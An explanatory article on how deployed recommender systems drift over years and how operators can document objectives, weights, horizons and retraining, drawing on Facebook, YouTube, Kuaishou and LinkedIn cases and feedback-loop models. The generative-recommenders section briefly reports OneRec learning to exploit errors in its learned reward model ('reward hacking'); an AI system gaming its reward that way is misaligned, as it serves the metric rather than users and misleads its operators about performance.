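# How deployed recommender systems change over years, and how to document the change

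## What it means for a recommender system to drift

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. These systems fill social media feeds, pick the next clip in a video app and choose which products a shop shows a returning customer. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social platforms adopted them later, in the 2010s.

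Most deployed recommender systems learn from engagement signals, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and return visits. Operators periodically refit the models on new behaviour, some of which is a reaction to the system's own earlier recommendations. The recommendations can therefore change a lot over a few years without anyone at the company having decided that they should. To document that change, one has to know which parts of the system can introduce it.

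### How a feed comes about

The stock of possible items may run to billions, and no platform can afford to score every one of them each time somebody opens the app. A fast and rough search, candidate generation, therefore cuts the stock to a few hundred. A ranking model then estimates, for each remaining item, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, watch it for a long time and so on. A formula turns those estimates into one number, in its simplest form a weighted sum:

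score(u, i) = w₁ · P(like | u, i) + w₂ · P(comment | u, i) + w₃ · P(long view | u, i) + …

Here u is the user, i is the item, P(like | u, i) is the predicted probability of a like, and the w's are weights that people at the company set. The platform sorts the items by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the whole list, for instance to keep one prolific poster from filling the screen. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such pipelines, also lists fairness and monetisation among the purposes of re-ranking. The user scrolls, the platform logs what happened, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model.

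*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline at a company with 1.2 billion members. The recommender predicts actions such as a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). LinkedIn trained its older ranking model on three weeks of feed data, then updated it daily with new data. The training set kept only a random tenth of the posts that members saw and did not click. Such a sampling rule is worth documenting, even if it seems minor, because it affects what the model learns.

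The model estimates how a user will react to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes social media recommenders as actuarial for this reason, much as an insurer prices one driver's policy using the records of similar drivers. A person's feed can therefore change because similar users start behaving differently, even if her own behavior stays the same. The predictions are also weak for any single post. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Because the predictions are useful in aggregate, one user's odd week of recommendations is poor evidence that anything has changed.

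### Why retraining resembles reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning means training a system to choose actions that raise a total reward over time, using the results of its earlier actions. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, explain the vocabulary with an imaginary video app that plays one clip after another. The *state* is the situation in which the app must choose, here the user's history of watching and skipping. The *action* is the next clip. The *policy* is the rule that leads from state to action. After each action comes a *reward*, a number such as the seconds watched, and the formula that produces it is the *reward function*. Training looks for the policy with the highest discounted sum of rewards:

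r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … up to step H

The reward at step t is r_t. H is the planning horizon, or how far ahead the system counts the consequences of a recommendation. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. With γ at 0.9, a minute of viewing ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a minute now.

A designer could hand-write a policy for the app that shows recent clips on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. Users would get bored, and the app would never find other topics they might have liked. A reinforcement learning algorithm instead tries different clips, measures the viewing time and adjusts the policy, so the designer only has to specify the reward.

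Few platforms used reinforcement learning when Gilbert and colleagues published their white paper in 2022. They described Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Snapchat as using supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples and judges it by accuracy, though they noted a push within Google towards reinforcement learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which accuracy is the reward and the horizon is a single step. Taken alone, a ranking model trained this way therefore has no term for future outcomes.

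Repeated retraining makes a recommender system depend on its own earlier versions. Suppose a platform fits its model on January's log. February's feeds consist of the items that this model scored highest, so February's log holds many reactions to those items and almost none to the items near the bottom. When the platform refits on February's log in March, the new model depends on what the January model showed people, and this continues for as long as the service runs. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same observation about reinforcement learning policies, whose parameters reflect data collected under earlier versions.

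The appendix to the white paper by Gilbert and colleagues maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter the population they are about. The state is the population's current distribution of behaviour, the action is releasing a model with certain parameters, and the policy is the rule for refitting the model. The model's error on the resulting population takes the place of the reward. In their example, video thumbnails showing a celebrity predict clicks very well at first. Once a recommender relies on them, makers of poor videos add celebrities too, and the correlation weakens. The next refit therefore uses data with a different pattern from the one the last model learned.

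The resemblance is limited because refitting a model does not select recommendations for their effects a month later, and the performative setting assumes that each refit has its whole effect in one step, so there is nothing to plan for. Gilbert and colleagues point to a different hazard: success in this setting means a highly predictable population, and people can become easier to predict without being any better served.

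People also form an outer loop when a company keeps redeploying models in pursuit of a goal, which the same white paper calls "human-driven RL". LinkedIn's new ranking model is an example. Hertel and colleagues report that in randomised comparisons with the old model, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, and that it now serves most of the feed's traffic. A company that tries variants for years and keeps those that raise such figures is doing trial and error towards a reward, whatever algorithm the variants use. The analogy with RL is limited, because nobody in that process has specified a discount factor (γ), and the effective horizon is probably not much longer than the experiments. But someone documenting the system needs much the same facts in either case: what counted as success, and which data each version learned from.

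### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is change over months or years in what a deployed system recommends to comparable users, whatever its cause. Two users are comparable if, for example, both open new accounts in the same country and watch the same twenty videos, one in 2023 and the other in 2026. If the later user's recommendations contain longer videos, angrier ones or more advertising, the system has drifted.

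Drift is different from the narrowing of one person's feed within an evening or a week. Someone who watches three boxing clips tonight will probably get more boxing, even though the model's parameters haven't changed since this morning. Only the input has changed, and it can change a lot. LinkedIn's new model, for example, takes in up to 1,000 of a member's recent post impressions. A system could narrow everybody's feed like this without drifting, provided it narrowed feeds the same way five years ago. It could also drift considerably while no individual feed gets narrower.

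Comparing populations at one point in time can give the opposite result from following one population through time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners whose recommender was periodically retrained on their choices. At the end of the simulation, populations that followed recommendations more often appeared to consume more varied items. Within a single population, however, individual variety fell over time under every algorithm tested. A simulation of individual consumption doesn't prove anything about drift on a live platform, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons made at a single point in time.

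Drift has four sources, of which engineers' edits are the easiest to assign dates to. These edits range from a small change to one weight to a replacement of the ranking model. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other reactions, with weights set by hand and an adjustment for how close the user is to the poster. Both examples come from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

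Retraining on new data can alter recommendations while the code stays the same. LinkedIn's daily updates compute the model's error only on new interactions, and very active members dominate each day's data. Hertel and colleagues say they have so far seen no evidence that this degrades the model for less active members. That is reassuring about prediction quality, but prediction quality could stay stable while the feed as a whole slowly tilts towards the tastes of heavy users.

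Users change as well. They age, move, and lose interest in things, and new groups join. Since the model pools similar people, a change in many of them alters what it recommends to the next person with the same profile. Some of this is preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants rather than in the system's estimate of what the user wants. The two are hard to tell apart from a log. A listener who gets more jazz this year may have come to like jazz, or she may always have liked it and the recommender took three years to detect that.

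Changes in the supply of content can change the feed even if the model and users stay the same, because a recommender can only choose from what people make. On TikTok, videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the company lifted its length limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan tentatively suggests that viewers are more likely to finish short videos and that the ranking favors videos that people finish, which gives creators a reason to make more short ones.

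In practice the sources of drift overlap. Facebook meant its 2018 ranking formula to bring back posts from friends and family. By the following year the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. A log entry reading "2018: new ranking formula" would be accurate but would omit most of this. Publishing source code has a similar limitation. When X released the code of its recommendation algorithm in January 2026, Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Such notes could document edits quite well, but they would contain little information about the data, the users or the posts.

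### Three kinds of feedback

After finding where a change entered, we still have to determine whether the system's own output caused it. A war will fill a video app with war footage whichever recommender the app uses. But if creators turn to outrage because the system recommends it, that is feedback. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback.

In *control feedback*, a system uses a fixed rule to choose its next action based on the state it observes. For example, a thermostat switches on the furnace when the room cools. In a video feed, a user skips two football clips and the app plays a cooking clip next. The skips don't change the rule, so the same skips tomorrow would produce the same response. Most narrowing within a session is of this kind.

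*Behaviour feedback* changes the rule for choosing recommendations. If people who skip football keep watching cooking clips, the app will offer them cooking sooner once the platform refits its model on the month's viewing. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a person starts watching violent extremist videos on YouTube and the system learns to offer nothing else, an outcome that the engineers did not choose and the viewer did not request.

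*Exogenous feedback* passes through the world outside the system's formal specification. For example, creators notice which videos the app promotes and make more like them, so the stock of videos changes. Lambert and colleagues describe a news recommender trained on clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait headlines. The designers had treated the articles as fixed, but the incentive to be seen changed them.

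Gilbert and colleagues use "drift" only for exogenous feedback, which is narrower than behavioural drift as defined above. They also distinguish exogenous feedback from distribution shift, the usual machine learning term for new data that no longer resembles the training data. The term "distribution shift" applies whatever the cause of the mismatch, whereas "exogenous feedback" means that the deployed system is part of the cause.

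The same paper argues that a designer could in principle include the outside world in the model and plan for it, given rich enough observations and a long enough horizon. It expresses doubt that this works in practice and treats some exogenous feedback as unavoidable. That seems right for creators, who read the news, copy each other and respond to rival platforms. This unavoidable feedback is also the main reason to keep a record over time, because designers who cannot predict its effects can still write down what they assumed and check it later.

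### Who needs a record of drift

The operator needs a dated record of changes to trace causes. Lambert and colleagues point out that current parameters, stored data and the environment jointly govern how a learning system evolves, which makes it difficult to trace a failure to its origin. A team that finds its feed full of outrage in 2026 needs to look up when each weight changed, what data each refit used, and what else was happening on the platform at the time. Without dates for all of these, the team will tend to blame the latest edit.

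An outside auditor can test a team's account of its system only if the account makes statements that could turn out false. "We optimise for meaningful experiences" is too vague to check. An auditor can compare logs and the live feed with a list of the user actions the system predicts, their weights, the period in which those weights applied and the change in recommendations the team expected from them.

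A regulator mainly needs to know what the company was optimising, whether that goal was acceptable, and what the company could have foreseen. Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report, a document that a system's owners revise throughout its life, mainly with trade regulators and standards bodies in mind. A regulator can't learn from the model's weights alone which alternatives the designers considered or what they did once a warning sign appeared, so the record must include both.

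Researchers and civil society groups mostly study platforms from the outside. Gilbert and colleagues expect the civil society groups to spot effects that designers never anticipated. When Narayanan wrote his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he knew of only two published studies by major platform companies on the effects of their own algorithms. He thought researchers were far from being able to observe the feedback loops in full, partly because they lacked access. A dated history of changes and figures on what different groups of users were shown would help outside researchers and groups most. A researcher whose survey panel became angrier in the spring of 2018 could then at least find out that Facebook had changed its ranking formula that year, and look for users whom the change reached later or not at all.

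## Recording what the system is trained to maximise

A dated history of changes helps an investigator only if each entry states what the system was maximising at the time. Gilbert and colleagues point out that promoting posts likely to collect many likes has very different effects from promoting posts likely to draw long comments.

### Stating an objective precisely

To reconstruct why a feed ranked one post above another on a given day, a reader needs to know the signals, their weights, the planning horizon, the retraining interval and any rules applied after scoring.

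Two posts compete for the top of a feed. The model predicts that a certain user will like post A with probability 0.10 and comment on it with probability 0.01. For post B the figures are 0.05 and 0.03. If a like is worth 1 and a comment is worth w, then

score(A) = 0.10 + 0.01w

score(B) = 0.05 + 0.03w

The scores are equal at w = 2.5. With w at 2, A wins by 0.12 to 0.11, and with w at 3, B wins by 0.14 to 0.13. An engineer who raises w from 2 to 3 therefore reverses the order of every pair of posts like these, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. The order depends only on the ratio of the weights (doubling both leaves it unchanged), so a log entry reading "comment weight 3" doesn't explain the ranking unless the log also gives the weight of a like.

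Refitting the model on fresh data can also change the ranking, even if w stays at 3. If the new version predicts a comment rate of 0.02 for post A, A's score rises to 0.16 and A moves back above B, which stays at 0.14. The comment weight at which B overtakes A rises from 2.5 to 5. A log of the weights alone would not record this change, so the log should also include refit dates.

Then suppose the platform halves the score of any post whose author the user has already seen that day. If this applies to A, its score falls to 0.08 and B ranks first again.

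The planning horizon in this example is a single step, and lengthening it can also change the ranking. Suppose video X is expected to bring five minutes of viewing now and nothing later, while video Y is expected to bring four minutes now and three on the next visit. A one-step system ranks X first. A two-step system with a discount factor of 0.9 ranks Y first, because it scores Y at 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 minutes and X at 5.

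The record should explain each signal as well as name it, because a signal's meaning depends on the screen layout. *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, contrasts two layouts. In one, users scroll through two columns of thumbnails and tap what they want to watch, so a click is a good sign of interest. In the other, which is the most common, videos play automatically and viewing time becomes the important signal. A redesign that moved users from one layout to the other would change the training data even if the formula stayed the same.

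An entry for the imaginary feed could be as short as this:

- Signals: predicted probability of a like and of a comment of any length, main feed only.
- Weights: like 1, comment 3 (comment 2 until 4 March).
- Planning horizon: one step.
- Retraining: every night, on the previous day's log.
- After scoring: halve the score if the user has already seen the author that day.

Gilbert and colleagues propose a Reward Report template in which designers also explain some of their choices, including how they settled the scale of each term, and list metrics they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. These tuning metrics are easy to skip but probably matter more than the weights. If a team tries many sets of weights and keeps whichever raises time in the app, time in the app is the objective in practice, even if it appears nowhere in the formula. Oversight metrics, which the company monitors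 but deliberately leaves out of the reward function, need their own line with the reason for the omission.

### Objectives that companies changed on purpose

YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012 is the simplest case. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately dropped by 20%. Anyone still judging the recommender by views would have concluded that it had broken. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video earned four or five. Most viewers never answer these surveys, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. That model is part of the objective, so a record should give its version and refit dates, as it would for any other model.

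Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" had many more terms. X has published ranking code, but Facebook's weights reached the public through leaked documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described an internal point system in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, before Facebook adjusted the points for the closeness of the users' relationship. With a comment weight of 30, post B in the example above scores 0.95 and post A scores 0.40.

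Facebook then revised the weights several times. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) traces the changes for emoji reactions. From 2017, every emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to four in 2018, lowered the weight of all emoji reactions to 1.5 in 2020, and set the angry face's weight to zero that September.

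Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report on European political parties, one of which estimated that the new formula had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that activity on Facebook did not fall.

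The company replied that this is a known hazard of ranking. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to track down such problems. A spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that Facebook was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, so that it could reduce the distribution of that content.

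Leaked memos are a selection, and the people who write memos about harm are often employed to look for it. Still, the result from September 2020 is awkward for the company. If removing the term caused no measurable drop in activity, it is hard to see how the company had benefited from using it for three years. A record with an oversight metric for misinformation, and a threshold that forced a review, might have led the company to ask this in 2019, though somebody would still have had to act on it.

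### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

In the examples so far, people chose the weights and the system optimised only for the next step. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), by Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, describes an early production use of reinforcement learning at YouTube. The model was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model did the ranking.

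The policy assigns a probability to each of several million videos. REINFORCE, the training algorithm, raises the probability of each logged recommendation according to the reward that followed it. A video the user did not click gets a reward of zero. For clicked videos, the paper says only that the reward reflects "different user activities". The system adds up rewards over a 4–10 hour horizon, and new events enter the training data within a day.

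The log is a problem because, as with any repeated retraining, older versions of the recommender produced it, along with other recommenders on the site. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10, and an old system that showed the worst items most often. Without a correction, the learned probability of each item ends up proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. By that formula, the two middle items get about 14% each and the best item gets under 5%.

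The remedy is to multiply each logged example by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy picks video a for a user in state s, and β is the estimated probability that the old mixture of systems picked it. A video that the old system rarely showed thus counts for more when it does appear. Because the ratio can become enormous, the engineers capped it at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, the time that users spent watching fell by 0.52%.

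A further correction accounts for YouTube showing a page of videos rather than one. It multiplies the update for each video by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the policy draws and π is the probability of picking that video on each draw. The factor is close to K while a good video is unlikely to make the page, and it shrinks towards zero once the video is likely to appear, which leaves room for other good videos.

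In live tests, adding some randomly varied recommendations to the training data raised viewing time by 0.07%. The first correction produced no significant change in viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the old model's top ranks nearly tripled. The correction for whole pages raised viewing time by 0.85%. Each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes.

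These experiments provide little evidence about the value of planning ahead. The old and new models in each test used the same reward function, so the gains came from better use of the data. The first correction is also a good reason to record the training method alongside the reward. It considerably changed which videos the system proposed, and an entry containing only the reward function would have omitted it.

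A test that did vary the horizon came soon afterwards in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced SlateQ, a method for estimating the long-term value of each video on a page (the "slate"). That value is the engagement expected from the video now plus the discounted value of the next page. The next page's value is the sum of its videos' long-term values, each weighted by its chance of a click. Without this method, the system would have to learn a separate value for every possible page.

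For the live test, the engineers replaced the estimate of immediate engagement in YouTube's homepage ranker with the long-term value and kept the other predictions. The discount depended on the time between visits:

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

so that a return tomorrow counted for more than a return next week. The test model had the same network structure and inputs as the production model. That makes the comparison a fair one, and over three weeks a small share of users had sessions with consistently and significantly more engagement time than the control group.

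Ie and colleagues show the size of the gain only as a plotted curve. They don't specify the time scale c or the cap on the length of user histories, so an outsider could not write down the objective from the paper. They describe an experiment and do not claim that YouTube launched the system.

### Training for return visits at Kuaishou

Kuaishou went further and rewarded its recommender for bringing people back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordinary weighted score with eight predictions, among them watch time, likes, comments and visits to a creator's page. An engineer chose the weights in the earlier example, but here a reinforcement learning policy sets each one between 0 and 4 every time the app requests more videos. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

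Two users could get different weights for a comment at the same moment, so there is no fixed table of weights to copy into the record. A useful entry would give the reward, the discount and the permitted range, plus a regular summary of the weights the policy chose for different groups of users.

The policy is trained mainly to minimise the time between a user closing the app and opening it again. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so the gap fourteen visits from now counts about half as much as the next one. (Whether a horizon like this gives a system an incentive to change its users is a separate question.) Return times are slow to observe, and they are noisy because events such as public holidays also affect them. The engineers therefore divide each return time by a prediction of it, and train separate policies for very active and less active users.

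They also add an immediate reward, the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Taken literally, this formula makes a like worth one second of viewing. A phrase such as "we reward watch time and interactions" would omit that weighting. The answer to the scaling question in a Reward Report should state it.

Cai and colleagues randomly split users to compare the policy with a standard automated search for good weights. After about 100 days, people with the new policy opened the app 0.450% more often. Daily active users were up by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. These gains are small, but the engineers say that 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention are statistically significant on short-video platforms. They say Kuaishou has fully launched the system.

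A simulation in the same paper gives some idea of how much the horizon contributed. With a basic version that ignored later visits, simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average. Looking ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 cut that to 1.961 days, and adding the remaining techniques cut it to 1.892. Planning across visits therefore helped, but less than the other techniques combined.

### Generative recommenders

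Since 2025, several companies have described recommenders built like language models. The best documented, Kuaishou's OneRec, assigns each video a short sequence of codes and generates the codes of the next videos to show, much as a chatbot generates words. A single model thus replaces separate candidate generation and ranking stages.

The first version, described in *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used direct preference optimisation, which compares better and worse outputs and raises the probability of the better ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The company deployed the model in its main feed and reported 1.6% more watch time.

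By June 2025 the team had added reinforcement learning. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that Kuaishou's older pipeline had accumulated hundreds of goals from users, creators and the platform, which were applied at different stages and conflicted with each other. In the new design, a reward system scores the videos the model generates, and training shifts the model towards videos with higher scores. OneRec then handled about 25% of requests in the main feeds of Kuaishou and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. Time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. Those figures are for the whole new system, so they don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

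Putting the goals in one place should make them easier to document. But a learned reward model can have errors, and a recommender trained on it can learn to exploit them. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists this "reward hacking" among the weaknesses of the first version. The second version therefore also learns from real users' behaviour. Its reward takes video length into account, because raw watch time favours long videos. Time in the app rose by 0.467% and 0.741% over the first version.

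The team also noticed that OneRec-V2 performed better online when its training data included traffic from OneRec's own recommendations. The report presents this as an opportunity for the system to improve itself through a continuous feedback loop. For someone tracking drift, it is a reason to record what share of each training set came from the system's own output.

The approach has spread beyond video feeds. *ReAlign* (2026) lists OneSearch, for shopping searches, and GR4AD, for advertising, among the industrial systems that train with related preference methods.

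It is disputable how much any of this has to do with long-term planning. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, align the generator with a reward model, in effect the ranker, and do not optimise long-term reward. If they are right, a reader can infer very little about the horizon from the phrase "trained by reinforcement learning". The record needs to state the horizon separately.

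Their own paper, on music recommendation, is a good model of how to state an objective:

reward = 1 if the user likes the track, plus 0.1 × the share of the track played

The discount factor is 0.9 per track, and the total covers an unbroken series of recommended tracks. The system uses tracks that the user searched for, but they add no reward. Readers can work out from this that one like counts as much as ten complete plays. Matveev and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset with a simulated listener, so their results are not evidence about a live service.

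### How far large feeds use it

Published evidence shows that at least two very large video platforms, YouTube and Kuaishou, have used reinforcement learning in their production recommenders. The clearest case at YouTube is the candidate generator from 2018, whose proposals still went through a separate ranker. This is broadly consistent with the 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues, which described YouTube as using supervised learning overall. The evidence is stronger for Kuaishou, which launched a system that sets ranking weights and had a generative one that served a quarter of requests in mid-2025. Ie and colleagues also mention work on several applications at Facebook, but do not say whether the main feed was among them.

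The papers don't show whether most other large feeds use reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues write that it is hard to deploy because feedback is sparse, nobody is sure how to design the reward, the infrastructure is demanding, and tests on old logs are unreliable. The OneRec team writes that reinforcement learning had shown limited impact in traditional architectures, although colleagues at the same company had reported significant gains from it in one such architecture two years earlier.

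Nearly all the live results on training with rewards from more than one step come from the companies' own engineers, who have more reason to publish a success than a failure. A company that says nothing may or may not be using the method. An auditor should therefore ask the operator whether any component is trained this way, which one, and what share of recommendations passes through it.

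## Predicting drift with feedback-loop models

Feedback-loop models are meant to predict how a recommender system will change once it trains on its own output, which even a complete entry for the objective does not show. Each model specifies how users respond to recommendations and how the platform retrains on those responses, then repeats the cycle many times, either mathematically or in simulation. The models in this section assume either that tastes never change or that exposure strengthens tastes people already have. They do not address whether a system could do better on its objective by changing what people want.

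### A loop with two topics

Suppose a video feed has two topics, boxing and cooking. Users click on 10% of the boxing clips they see and 8% of the cooking clips, and these rates never change. The feed starts evenly split between the two topics. At each retraining, the platform sets each topic's share of the feed in proportion to the clicks it received.

Out of the first 1,000 clips, 500 boxing clips bring 50 clicks and 500 cooking clips bring 40. Boxing therefore gets 50/90 of the next feed, or 55.6%. It now has more clips as well as the higher click rate, so its share rises again, to 61%. If x is boxing's share, then

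new x = 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.08(1 − x))

The odds, x/(1 − x), are easier to follow because each round multiplies them by 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. After ten rounds they are about 9.3 to 1, a share of about 90%. After twenty rounds the share is 99%.

The users' tastes haven't changed, but boxing's share of clicks has risen from 56% to 92%. An analyst who looked only at click totals might conclude that the users had become boxing fans. Clicks per clip shown are still 10% and 8%, and the log has to include impressions as well as clicks so that analysts can calculate these rates.

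The drift comes from the update rule, which counts clicks without adjusting for how often the platform showed each topic. If the platform divided clicks by impressions and set the shares in proportion to the resulting rates, boxing's share would go to 55.6% at the first retraining and stay there. YouTube's correction for what its older systems had shown, described in the previous section, serves a similar purpose. The speed of the drift depends on how often the platform retrains. Ten rounds take ten days if it retrains daily and ten months if it retrains monthly.

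Now suppose the platform reserves 10% of the feed for exploration and splits it evenly between the topics:

new x = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.08(1 − x))

Boxing's share then settles at 80%. At that share, boxing gets 83.3% of the clicks, so its next share is 0.9 × 83.3% + 5%, which is again 80%. The starting point doesn't matter, so a feed that began with 95% boxing would also fall to 80%. With a reserve of only 1%, boxing would settle at about 98%.

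The reserve lowers the click rate from 10% in an all-boxing feed to 9.6% in the 80/20 feed. That is 4% fewer clicks, which a team with click targets will probably notice.

### Fixed tastes, converging behaviour

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies the same problem with 100 simulated users and several kinds of recommender. "Algorithmic confounding" means that the log mixes what users like with what the system showed them.

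Each simulated user has a fixed utility for every item, meaning the benefit she would get from it. She knows 98% of this utility in advance, on average. At each step she picks the one item with the highest value of

known utility × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in her list. An item in tenth place counts for only 16% of its known utility, so position matters a lot. Nobody consumes the same item twice, and ten new items arrive at every step.

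Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one given every user's true utilities. The ordinary ones ranked items by popularity, by matching attributes, by friends' choices, or by matrix factorisation, which infers a short list of numbers for each user and each item from past behaviour. Depending on the run, the recommenders trained either once, after 50 steps, or after ten steps and then at every step.

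The simulation measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them consumed. Two users with 50 items each, 20 of them in common, score 20/80 = 0.25. Users with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the simulation counted only the overlap beyond what the same users had under ideal recommendations.

After a single training, a small excess appeared and then faded. With repeated training, the excess kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without increasing users' utility. The users who got the least utility generally had the largest excess, so the harm fell mainly on people whose tastes the system represented badly.

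The comparison between the two kinds of run is imperfect because a recommender that trained only once could offer only items that existed at that time. Since nobody consumes an item twice, users would gradually have used up its good suggestions and turned to newer items. This may account for some of the fading, but the growth under repeated training is harder to explain away.

Chaney and colleagues found that matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users more alike by about the same amount, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. A company that monitored only how alike its users were would miss this difference. They also warn that tests on old logs favour recommenders that resemble the one that produced the logs, so an offline accuracy score could stay high while the feed narrows. They advise companies to record which recommender was running when each observation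 of behaviour was made.

### Tastes that grow with exposure

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) drop the assumption of fixed tastes. They give each user a number μ for her interest in each item, and μ can change whenever the system shows her the item. They call an interest degenerate if μ eventually moves further from its starting point than any fixed limit. The degeneracy is strong if μ eventually stays beyond any such limit, and weak if μ may come back within the limit and cross it again.

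The simplest version of the model is

new μ = (1 + k)μ + b

with a click probability of 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Take b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, which gives a click probability of 73%. If k is 0.1, ten showings raise μ to 2.6 and the click probability to 93%. If k is −0.1, the item grows stale, and ten showings cut the click probability to 59%. The prediction thus depends on the sign of k, and Jiang and colleagues used synthetic data, so they have no estimate of it for real users.

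The theorems allow for randomness. Strong degeneracy follows if each change in interest is limited in size, and if interest tends to rise once it is high enough and fall once it is low enough, by at least some minimum amount in each case. Weak degeneracy needs only some chance that interest rises when it is above a certain level and some chance that it falls when it is below that level. Even an interest that usually drifts back to neutral meets this very mild condition, because over unlimited time a rare run of clicks will carry it past any limit. Only strong degeneracy is therefore very informative for a record that covers five years.

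Both theorems also assume that the system never stops showing the item. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether her interests degenerate, and that the recommender can only slow or speed up the process.

In their simulation, the system showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved her interest by a small amount in one direction and a skip moved it equally far in the other. Under every recommender except a random one, the items shown quickly narrowed to five. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two recommenders that had to learn from clicks. This is awkward for any team that treats prediction accuracy as a sign of health. (The random step sizes included negative ones, for which a click lowers interest, so only about half of the items could run away in the strong sense.)

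*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this model for having no rule for which items the system recommends and for treating items as unrelated. In the model, a user's reaction to one boxing clip doesn't help predict their reaction to the next. Collaborative filtering depends on relations between items, because it predicts a user's reactions from patterns across users and items. Jiang and colleagues had already listed the independence of items and users as a limitation of their model.

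Kalimeris and colleagues, at Harvard and Facebook, therefore modelled a matrix factorisation recommender. The system gives each item a score s for the user and predicts that she will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It picks items at random, with higher scores making selection more likely. The true probability that she likes the item is

σ(s) + c · a · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

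Here c, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user reinforces her opinions. The factor a is the room left for movement, which is 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one.

With c at 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. The system raises its score to correct the error, but by the time it predicts 79%, the true chance has risen to 85%. The gap shrinks as the user's opinion becomes firm, and at a score of 2 it is half a percentage point.

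Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this feedback loop has no stable equilibrium as long as the items differ along every feature the model uses. The system stops updating only when it has no estimate of the user at all. From any other state, each expected update makes its estimate more extreme. They leave the speed of this process as an open question.

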